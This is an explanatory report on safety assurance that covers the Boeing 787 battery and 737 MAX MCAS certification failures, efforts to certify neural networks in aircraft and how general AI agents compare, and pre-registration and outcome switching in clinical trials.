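Each 787 carried two identical eight-cell lithium-ion batteries. The main battery supplied electrical equipment, and the auxiliary battery started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. A cell in the auxiliary battery had short-circuited and overheated, and the heat had spread to the other seven. Nine days later, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. The FAA grounded the American 787s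 the same day.

Boeing had predicted that a cell would vent, releasing gas or smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours. When the two batteries failed, the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. At the predicted rate, the expected number of events in that time was about 0.005, so the actual number was almost 400 times as high. The chance of two or more events would have been about 1 in 74,000. Even if the rate applied to each battery separately, the expected number would only double to about 0.01. Two events are enough to reject the predicted rate, though too few to estimate the true rate well.

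The prediction came from experience with about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design that GS Yuasa, their maker, had in service. None had failed. If that many cells ran continuously, they would accumulate more than 120 million hours in a year, so the sample was not obviously too small. The weak point was the assumption that cells in an aircraft would work under much the same conditions. Industrial cells do not go through repeated changes of altitude, for example, and the NTSB found no documented comparison of the two uses.

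Boeing also misjudged what would happen after a cell failed. It classed venting with fire as catastrophic and venting without fire as hazardous. It considered overcharging the only known cause of fire, so it required the chance of overcharging to be below one in a billion hours. It assumed that an internal short circuit would make only one cell vent, without fire, so it classed short circuits as hazardous, for which the allowed probability is a hundred times higher. According to the NTSB, Boeing did not explicitly discuss or justify this assumption in its safety assessment.

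The main evidence for the assumption was a single test in November 2006, when GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a prototype battery. The cell released smoke, but its neighbours did not vent. GS Yuasa ran the test at the usual temperature of the equipment bay, about 10 to 15 °C, although the battery could operate at up to 70 °C. It also left the battery case ungrounded, although the case is grounded in the aircraft. After the two incidents, Japanese investigators ran the nail test on three batteries. The failure spread in the two batteries they grounded and stayed in one cell in the third. In an American test at 70 °C, it spread to all eight cells even without grounding.

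A warning came in July 2009, two months before Boeing completed the safety assessment, when a battery vented during a test of the electrical system. At a hearing in 2013, a Boeing representative cited that event as favourable evidence because the failure had not spread to other cells. The NTSB rejected this reasoning. The test had not been designed to find out whether a failure would spread, so no pass criterion had been set in advance.

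The special conditions prohibited the kind of runaway heating that occurred in Boston. But the documents that Boeing and the FAA had agreed on did not link that condition to a specific hazard, assumption, battery requirement and test. Boeing and the FAA missed this gap in several reviews. The NTSB concluded that the missing links probably helped to hide the need for a test in which engineers deliberately make one cell overheat. The industry's battery standard has included such a test since 2017.

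In the redesign, Boeing put more insulation between the cells, enclosed each battery in a sealed steel box and added a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The FAA approved the changes in April 2013. The aircraft should now survive the failure of a whole battery, so its safety depends much less on how often cells fail. In January 2014 a battery failed on another Japan Airlines 787, parked at Narita airport. According to the Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014), a technician saw white smoke outside the aircraft, and only one cell had vented.

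### The assumed pilot response on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

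In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, so the limit rose to 2.5 degrees. Indonesian investigators found that this allowed much more movement than Boeing had specified in the original safety assessment, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

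Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice and counteract MCAS if it activated by mistake. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, or just over 1 degree in those four seconds, and Boeing expected pilots to cope with that. At the same speed, the original limit would have stopped the movement after little more than two seconds, whatever the pilots did, but the new limit let it continue for about nine. The pilots' reaction, which had been a backup to the limit, became the main protection.

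MCAS could also act again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. Boeing judged that several mistaken activations would be no worse than one, because it assumed the pilots would fully undo each of them.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four seconds. The three-second reaction time dates from the 1960s or earlier, when crews constantly monitored their autopilots. In a NASA study that the review cites, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond to abnormal events, even when they expected the events. Boeing had therefore relied on a figure that the regulator accepted, though neither had good evidence for it.

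Boeing classed a mistaken activation in normal flight as major. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing checked this in a simulator by having pilots respond when the stabiliser moved by itself. It did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement, or the other warnings that the same fault would set off. After the 2016 change, pilots evaluated the hazard in a simulator again and Boeing kept the classification, but it did not fully revisit the written analysis. The joint review found that the safety assessment stopped at revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the aircraft entered service with revision E.

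Because the failure was classed as major, Boeing did not have to analyse it more rigorously, according to the Indonesian investigators' conclusions quoted by AirInsight. For some less common flight conditions, Boeing did class a mistaken activation as hazardous, which carries a limit of one in 10 million. It met the limit partly by counting a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The joint review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

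On 29 October 2018, one angle sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the other. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor fault, killing 157.

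Another Lion Air crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft on the flight before the first crash. They switched off the stabiliser's motor, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely, so an adequate response was possible. The Indonesian investigators assigned some of the blame to Lion Air's maintenance and pilots. But the crews on that flight and the two that crashed responded differently from one another, and the NTSB found that none of them did what Boeing had assumed. The crews also knew less than they could have, because MCAS was removed from the draft of the pilots' operating manual during certification.

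### Why the FAA missed the change

An up-to-date certification plan should have brought the enlarged MCAS to the FAA's attention. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed function. Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but the information was spread across many documents and groups. The hazard analysis reached the FAA too late to influence the design.

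According to the joint review, the FAA would probably have required an issue paper if its technical staff had known the details, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way. Work on that paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move to raise or lower the nose. This judgement was made with hindsight, but it is plausible. The rules for modified aircraft made the problem harder to see because they direct attention to the parts that change and the parts those changes affect. The angle sensors were the same as on the previous 737, so they fell outside both groups, although a powerful new function now depended on them.

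Boeing's own employees did much of the review. US law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's employees to approve documents and tests on its behalf. The FAA initially let Boeing's unit of these employees accept about 40 per cent of the certification plans for the 737 MAX, and later delegated more. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own engineers, then delegated those as well. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The joint review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did this work.

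Its members did not object to delegation in general. Most aviation authorities delegate some work because manufacturers have expertise that the authorities lack. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposals independently. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

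### Reforms after the crashes

Boeing rewrote MCAS before the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. The *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second. The new software compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. As with the 787 battery, the new design limits the damage if the original assumption is wrong.

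Congress changed the approval process in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. For critical design features, the FAA may not delegate the review of a safety assessment until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. The FAA must also approve the individual employees who act on its behalf at a large manufacturer.

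The FAA's own rules and guidance changed more slowly. An advisory committee had recommended better rules for safety assessments by 2002, and the joint review complained in 2019 that applicants could still use "geriatric guidance". The FAA adopted new rules in August 2024. In October 2023 it had revised the order that sets out how applicants and the FAA use certification plans, but according to the FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), the revision only updated references to the agency's offices and made minor formatting changes.

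The assumption about pilots is harder to fix by changing a rule, because someone has to measure how crews respond when several warnings go off at once. In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to develop methods for validating such assumptions and to use them in certification. A joint FAA-industry study had already found in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

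## Certifying neural networks for aircraft

Aircraft regulators have spent several years working out how to certify neural networks, so aviation is the most direct test of whether developers can commit in advance to what a learned system will do. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which a training program adjusts until the network's outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples. Engineers choose the examples and the network's layout, but they do not write the weights themselves. Most progress so far has been on small networks whose failure would do little harm.

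### Why DO-178C does not fit

The airborne software standard DO-178C requires developers to trace their code to written requirements, which is easy for ordinary software. If an alarm has to sound below 500 feet, a reviewer can find the line that compares the altitude with 500. But a network that recognises signs has no single weight that stands for "red background". Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, conclude that developers cannot meet the traceability objectives for such a model. DO-178C allows configuration files, and a developer could try to treat the weights as one. The developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that the file produces, which is feasible for a short table but not for a large network.

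Test coverage measures which parts of the code have run during testing. In ordinary software, if no test reaches the code that handles a failed sensor, either a test is missing or the code does something nobody asked for. A neural network's code, by contrast, has almost no branches, because it performs the same arithmetic on every input. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input ran 100 per cent of the code. A developer can therefore meet the coverage objective with a single test and learn almost nothing, since any unwanted behaviour comes from the weights.

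DO-178C does not apply these objectives at Level D, the lowest level that has any, so neither problem blocks approval there, even though nobody understands a Level D network any better than a Level A one.

### A network that reads runway signs

The same three researchers tried the Level D route in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, a study hosted by NASA. They built a network that finds airport signs in images from a taxiing aircraft's camera, and considered three uses for it.

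| Use | Protection if the network is wrong | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Reads signs aloud to the pilot | The pilot can still see the sign | D |
| Warns the pilot about a "do not enter" sign, then brakes if the pilot does not react | The pilot can override it or switch it off | C |
| Guides an aircraft that taxis by itself | None from a pilot | B or A |

The network is the same in all three, so the use alone determines how much evidence the developer needs.

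The researchers wrote numbered requirements for the system. It had to recognise signs up to 75 metres away and within 20 degrees to either side, in normal light and clear visibility, and respond within half a second. It had to find at least 95 per cent of the signs. A detection counted as correct if the network named the right type of sign and drew a box that overlapped the true one by more than half. The researchers picked the numbers arbitrarily, so the study shows how to write such requirements but gives no reason to think 95 per cent is safe.

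They found no public collection of airport sign pictures, so they produced 500 images in a flight simulator, using four American airports. They used 55 per cent for training, 15 for tuning and 30 for testing, and added about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. Because the network learns its function from the training images, they treated those images as part of the software's requirements and reviewed them like written requirements. They also sorted the test images into folders named after the requirement each group tested.

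The network found more than 99 per cent of the signs in the combined test images. The researchers concluded that a developer could meet all the necessary Level D objectives. They did not demonstrate some objectives, such as compatibility with the aircraft's computer, but argued that these could be met because the work is the same as for ordinary software.

The 99 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. The network at first did worse on the test images than on the tuning images, so the researchers studied its mistakes, added training images, corrected faulty labels and tested again until it passed. These were sensible fixes, but stopping at the first pass creates the same problem as rerunning batches of 59 cooling calculations until one stays below the limit. There were also too few real images to show that the network met the requirement to miss no more than 5 per cent of signs. Even getting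 all 50 right would not have been enough, because a network that misses almost 6 per cent would do that about one time in 20. The researchers meant the real images only to demonstrate the method.

The score also ignores most false alarms. It divides correct detections by the number of real signs, so detecting a sign where there is none does not lower it. The researchers checked for false alarms only in a separate set of difficult images. That may be acceptable when the system reports to a pilot, but the Level C version could brake for a sign that does not exist.

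For Level C and above, Dmitriev and colleagues offered only ideas they were still evaluating. One was to combine dissimilar components so that each could qualify at a lower level. Another was to record the range of activity inside the network during normal tests and raise an alarm if activity later left that range.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to control the learning process instead of tracing individual weights, an approach it calls learning assurance. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and copes with new or slightly altered inputs.

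EASA worked out the steps with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through tests. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W, whose middle peak is a test of the trained model before anyone installs it on aircraft hardware.

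| Stage | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Defines the task, the operating conditions and the performance needed |
| Data management | Creates separate training, validation and test sets that fit the requirements |
| Learning process management | Chooses the measures of success, the designs to try and the way to select a model |
| Training | Trains and compares models without using the test set |
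| Learning process verification | Evaluates the one selected model on the test set |
| Implementation | Converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer |
| Verification after conversion | Checks that speed, memory use and accuracy are still good enough |
| Independent data and learning verification | Checks that the data met the requirements and that the developer used it correctly |

In the first three stages, the developer declares in advance the network's operating domain, or operating envelope, and sets requirements for the completeness, accuracy and labelling of the data. EASA also wants a numerical bound on how much worse the model could do on new inputs, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

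In a textbook example of such a bound, if a model gets a fraction *e* of *n* independent test images wrong, its true error rate is below *e* + √(1.5/*n*) with at least 95 per cent confidence. With 10,000 images and 1 per cent wrong, the bound is about 2.2 per cent. Cutting the margin √(1.5/*n*) to a tenth of its size takes a hundred times as many images, so this kind of testing cannot demonstrate failure rates nearly as low as those for Level A.

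The formula assumes that the test images played no part in choosing the model. Cima and colleagues warn that developers who evaluate several models on the test set without careful controls can invalidate the guarantee. The formula also assumes that the aircraft will encounter the same mix of conditions as in the test set. Cima and colleagues therefore want the system to monitor its inputs in flight and detect those that do not fit the data it was developed for.

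Much therefore depends on how well the developer describes the operating domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) criticizes the lack of further guidance on how to do this. Developers can easily list the weather and the distance to a sign, but a camera will also pick up puddles, glare and advertising boards that they did not think to list.

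EASA is cautious about its own method. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will at first reject learned components at Levels A and B. Elsewhere it will accept only components trained before installation by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer.

### Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are considering a different foundation for software that existing standards cannot handle. Under this approach, called Overarching Properties, a developer has to argue that a product has three properties:

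- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is what people actually want from the product.
- **Correctness:** the product does what its definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The MCAS software on the 737 MAX had correctness without intent, since it met requirements that were themselves wrong.

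*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to a hypothetical Level A system. The FAA sponsored the work, but the paper is not FAA policy. After landing, each of three cameras feeds a network that estimates how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A flight computer uses the three estimates to steer.

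The example network is tiny, with images shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels, and its data came from one simulated runway, but its results show why the operating domain matters. A version trained on morning images had an average squared error of 2.3 in the morning and 103.4 at night. One trained on all conditions had errors of 2.7 to 3.7 in daylight and 15.7 at night. If the developer had set a single pass mark for the average over all conditions, the weak result at night could have gone unnoticed.

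Paul and colleagues put a filter in front of each network to block inputs unlike the network's training data. They also require one dataset for developing the network and a logically independent one for qualifying it, so that developers cannot tune the network to its final test.

Innocuity is the hardest property to argue, because nobody can identify the parts of a network that its requirements did not call for. The researchers instead have engineers list the ways the network could contribute to harm and address each with a requirement on either the network or the equipment that uses its output. In their example, the flight computer must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. They concede that it is hard to prove such a list complete, and that a network may give a wrong answer to an ordinary input.

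The disagreement check works only if the networks make different mistakes. If a shared gap in the training data led all three to the same wrong position, the check would not detect the error. Engineers can use the argument to identify what they would have to show for a Level A network, but they still have to find the evidence.

### Rules and approvals in late 2026

The best-documented American case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. A small neural network replaces a slower calculation, and the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so Collins chose it as a Level D trial. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that records the agreed means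 of compliance.

That agreement settles what evidence the FAA will accept, but it does not approve a product. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals in Europe by the end of 2025. EASA's (2026) summary of its AI work, prepared for a September conference, lists guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved system. It is therefore unclear whether any airborne neural network has completed certification. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report on work done from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently.

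In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules, which cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. EASA plans a second proposal to adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance on more advanced automation, where the human user may be absent, and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

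The industry's joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. The committee began work in 2019. SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides from August 2025, gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, later listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first version will cover only Levels C and D, and only models that stop learning before they enter service.

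The FAA and EASA also want different things from the draft standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants requirements, with specific evidence, for properties such as the model's expected error and how much its output shifts when the input changes slightly. EASA worried mainly about whether the standard would be ready in time for EASA's own rules. Until the two regulators agree, a developer may have to satisfy each one separately.

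### Conditions behind the progress

The projects that got furthest had a frozen model, a narrow task, a defined range of inputs and a fallback for when the network was wrong. Developers also knew the right answer for every test, because somebody had labelled the sign or a simulator had recorded the aircraft's position.

A general-purpose AI agent, such as a language model that can browse the web, write programs and send messages, partly meets the first condition. Its developer can freeze the weights and test that exact version. But if the agent keeps notes or gains new tools, its behaviour can change even though the weights stay the same. Developers also often train agents by reinforcement learning, which the first version of the joint standard does not cover.

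Eight system requirements were enough to specify the runway-sign system because it had one job. An agent may have to do tasks as different as planning a holiday and repairing a database, and its inputs have no defined range because a web page can contain almost any text. A filter that blocked every input unlike the training data would either let nearly everything through or make the agent useless. The agent's actions also change what it encounters next, so a fixed set of test inputs cannot represent its work well.

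Whether an agent has a fallback depends on the job. A person can approve each payment before it goes out, and a programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file. The pilot in the Level D study is a good fallback because a pilot can read a sign at a glance. Someone supervising an agent's research may have no comparably quick way to see that the research is wrong.

A developer can meet more of the conditions by giving the agent less to do. If an agent only sorts invoices from known suppliers, and a clerk checks any unusual amount, the developer could write down its operating domain and set a pass mark. Evidence from that test would apply to the invoice work, but hardly at all to the same model with access to the company's bank account.

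## Clinical trials: registered protocols and switched outcomes

In a randomised clinical trial, researchers use chance to assign patients to a treatment or an alternative, such as a placebo (a dummy pill), and compare the two groups. They describe their plans in a protocol and pre-register the main points in a public database, such as the American ClinicalTrials.gov, ideally before the first patient joins.

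Patients in clinical trials vary a great deal, a problem mostly absent from bridge tests. Their blood pressure changes from day to day, and some recover without help. Two groups will differ a little even if the treatment does nothing, so a team that measures enough outcomes will probably find a difference that looks important.

### Why researchers name one outcome first

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if a useless treatment would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. Suppose a team tests a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes. The chance that none of them reaches significance is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64 per cent. Some false positives would make the drug look harmful, so the chance that at least one makes it look beneficial is lower, at about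 40 per cent.

Outcomes in real trials usually overlap, which lowers these figures. But researchers can also choose between time points, patient groups and ways of handling missing data, and each choice adds another opportunity to get a favorable result by chance. The same arithmetic applies when AI developers run many safety tests and publish the best results.

The usual remedy is to name a primary outcome, the single measure on which the team will judge the trial's success. The others become secondary outcomes, and an unexpected result among them is a reason to run another trial. A team that wants to give 20 outcomes equal standing can test each at the 0.25 per cent level, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive just under 5 per cent.

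### What a protocol contains

*SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), the current international guideline for trial protocols, lists 34 items that every protocol should cover. These include answers to most of the seven questions from the bridge test. The table's example is an imaginary trial of a new pill for high blood pressure.

| Question | What SPIRIT 2025 asks for | Example |
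|---|---|---|
| What do its authors claim? | Objectives for benefits and harms | The pill lowers blood pressure more than a placebo does. |
| Under which conditions? | Who can take part, where, and what other care they may have | Adults aged 40 to 75 with untreated high blood pressure, at 12 clinics |
| Against which hazards? | How the team defines and looks for harms | Staff ask about fainting and test kidney function at every visit. |
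| By what method will they show it? | Outcomes, random allocation, blinding and statistical methods | Neither patients nor staff know who has the real pill. |
| What result counts as pass or fail? | No separate item, but the type of comparison and the statistical methods imply it | The difference favours the pill and is significant at the 5 per cent level. |
| Who judges? | Who oversees the trial, and their conflicts of interest | A board with no ties to the manufacturer reviews the data. |
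| How may people change the statement? | A version date, and a plan for telling people about important changes | The team numbers and dates each version and sends it to the ethics committee. |

Chan and colleagues want the primary outcome to specify the exact measurement, how the team will express it for each patient, how it will combine the patients' results and when it will take the measurement. Instead of just "blood pressure", a protocol might specify the average change in systolic pressure (the higher of the two usual numbers) from the start of the trial to week 12. If it left out the week, the team could measure at weeks 4, 8 and 12 and report only the best result.

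The protocol must also justify the number of patients and state all the assumptions behind it. Suppose the pill's true effect is 5 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and patients' changes have a standard deviation of 15. To have a 90 per cent chance of a significant result, the trial needs about 189 patients in each group, calculated as 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × (15/5)². The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 1.28 from the 90 per cent chance. If the true effect is only 2.5 mmHg, the trial needs four times as many patients. A reviewer who sees the calculation beforehand can object that the trial is too small to detect a useful effect.

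A statistical analysis plan gives the remaining details, including which patients the team will count and how it will handle missing measurements. If the pill makes some patients dizzy and they leave the trial, an analysis of only those who stayed could make the pill look better than it is.

### The exact effect to be estimated

Even a precise outcome doesn't fully specify which treatment effect a trial will estimate. If a patient's blood pressure stays dangerously high, a doctor will prescribe a second drug, and the measurement at week 12 will reflect both drugs. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline that drug regulators and companies drew up together, calls the use of the second drug an intercurrent event. It asks teams to define an estimand, a precise description of the treatment effect they want to estimate. The estimand covers the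 treatments, the patients, the outcome, how to summarise the outcome across patients and how to handle intercurrent events. There are five main ways to handle these events.

| Strategy | Question it answers in the blood-pressure trial |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How much does the pill lower pressure, whatever else patients take? |
| Hypothetical | How much would it lower pressure if no second drug were available? |
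| Composite | How many patients reach a healthy pressure without a second drug? |
| While on treatment | How much does it lower pressure up to the point when a patient starts a second drug? |
| Principal stratum | How much does it help the kind of patient who would not need a second drug in either group? |

The choice between the treatment-policy effect and the hypothetical effect can change the result a lot. Suppose the new pill lowers blood pressure by 6 mmHg and the placebo does nothing. Nobody on the pill needs a second drug, but 30 per cent of the placebo group take one that lowers their pressure by 10 mmHg. The placebo group's average then falls by 3 mmHg, so the treatment-policy effect is 3 mmHg, while the hypothetical effect is 6 mmHg. Both are correct answers to different questions, but a team that chose between them after seeing the data could report the larger one.

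ICH also asks teams to state their key assumptions and plan analyses that test them. For example, a team might calculate how poor the outcomes of patients who dropped out would have to be to change the conclusion. The team should state in the final report whether it planned each analysis beforehand, added it while still blind to treatment assignments, or thought of it after seeing the results.

### Stopping early

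Researchers often look at the data before a trial ends, because it would be wrong to keep giving patients a harmful treatment or withhold one that clearly works. But each look adds another chance of a false positive. A team that tests a drug with no effect at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level, will wrongly find a benefit or harm about 14 per cent of the time. One common rule allows five looks but requires significance at about the 1.6 per cent level each time, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5 per cent.

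An independent data monitoring committee usually reviews the interim results. It sees the results for each group, but the people running the trial do not, so they cannot adjust their methods to suit the trend. Chan and colleagues ask investigators to state in the protocol who sits on the committee, whether it is independent of the sponsor, and who makes the final decision to stop the trial.

Stopping a trial early loses information even when the treatment works. PREVENT, a trial of a treatment for recurrent blood clots, ended early because the primary outcome already showed a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) write in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* that the trial might also have shown a reduction in deaths if it had run to the end.

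### Agreeing the design with the regulator

A company planning a trial that it hopes will support a drug's approval can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to assess the protocol, but only before the trial begins. The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) describes the procedure. The company usually meets the agency first, then submits the protocol with its planned analysis and specific questions. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days. If it agrees, it confirms in writing that the critical parts of the design, such as the dose, the outcomes and the rules for who may enter, are adequate.

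The agreement binds the FDA as well as the company. Once the trial starts, the FDA can depart from it only if the company consents in writing or a "substantial scientific issue" about safety or effectiveness emerges. If the company changes the primary outcome without asking, the FDA is no longer bound. The FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements between 1997 and 2016 and rescinded fewer than 1 per cent.

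An agreement does not guarantee approval, because the FDA still judges the application as a whole. The agency has been wary of promising too much. In 2009, the trade publication Pink Sheet reported that the FDA might play down the idea of an "agreement" in future (*FDA Says "Agreement" Does Not Have To Be Holy Grail Of SPA*).

In 2013 the FDA withdrew its agreement with the drug company Amarin on a trial called ANCHOR. The trial's primary outcome was the level of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, which served as a surrogate for the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Amarin's fish-oil drug lowered triglycerides as planned, but in large trials, other drugs had meanwhile improved patients' blood fats without preventing heart attacks. Pink Sheet reported that the FDA no longer accepted triglycerides as a surrogate. Amarin had met its acceptance criterion, but scientists had lost confidence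 that meeting it meant better health for patients. A later trial that counted heart attacks, strokes and similar events found about a quarter fewer with the drug, although critics suspect that the mineral oil in the placebo harmed the comparison group.

### Evidence that registration changes results

Kaplan and Irvin identified 55 large trials of drugs or supplements for cardiovascular disease in adults, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and costing more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, before publishing the results.

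Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop. Tougher comparisons do not account for it, because 60 per cent of the earlier trials and 64 per cent of the later ones used a placebo. A shortage of promising new drugs is also an unlikely cause, since earlier studies had already tested nearly all the treatments. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. They do not claim that registration caused the drop.

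Their tables contain two more reasons for doubt. Eighteen of the 25 later trials got their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so most of these teams planned their trials before they could register them. The outcomes also differed. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, while 21 of the 25 later trials counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events, which are harder to prevent. Very large trials often find no benefit anyway; of the 120 reviewed in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

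Psychologists have tried a stricter form of registration called a registered report. A journal reviews the study plan before anyone collects data and promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. In one comparison, Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 44 per cent of registered reports and 96 per cent of ordinary papers.

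Registration may not explain all of that large gap. A guarantee of publication removes much of the pressure to find a positive result, and researchers may choose the format for ideas they already doubt. *Preregistration in practice*, which cites the comparison, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 that were not preregistered and did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered group. Outside review of the plan and the promise to publish may therefore matter more than the dated record.

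### Outcome switching in leading journals

A registered outcome protects readers only if somebody compares it with the published one. In late 2015, a team at Oxford did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019, *COMPare*). The team looked for the outcomes specified before each trial began, using the protocol or, failing that, the registry, and then searched the article for each one. They judged the articles against CONSORT, a guideline for reporting finished trials, which allows changes to outcomes if the article discloses and explains them.

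The articles on 58 of the 67 trials (87 per cent) had at least one undisclosed discrepancy. This figure includes minor cases, such as a missing secondary outcome. The articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones, and those on 13 trials left out at least one primary outcome entirely. They also added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new, more than five per trial. The average trial had planned about 14 outcomes. If these were independent, the odds of at least one false positive would be roughly even.

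Goldacre and colleagues did not work out how often the switches made a treatment look better. They cite a 2015 review that found eight earlier studies of this question, in which switching favoured significant results in about half the trials.

The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong. This is a fair point, but it is not a reason for an article to hide the change. The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, although the Oxford team had needed one to seven hours per trial to do so. When the journal's editors defended a hepatitis C trial, they also confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after it ended. The Oxford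 team knew of two errors of its own among 756 discrepancies.

The comparison was possible because ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the earlier versions of each entry. A team can replace its primary outcome the day before it publishes, but the old one stays on record with its date. Goldacre and colleagues used this history to find the last version of each entry from before the trial began.

### Legitimate changes to a protocol

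Teams often have good reasons to change a plan. Suppose a trial team expected 300 heart attacks in three years but has counted only 120 across both groups after two. The team can extend the trial without biasing the result, because it cannot tell from the total which group is doing better. If the team had seen the results for each group and extended the trial because the drug had just missed statistical significance, readers would have reason to distrust the result.

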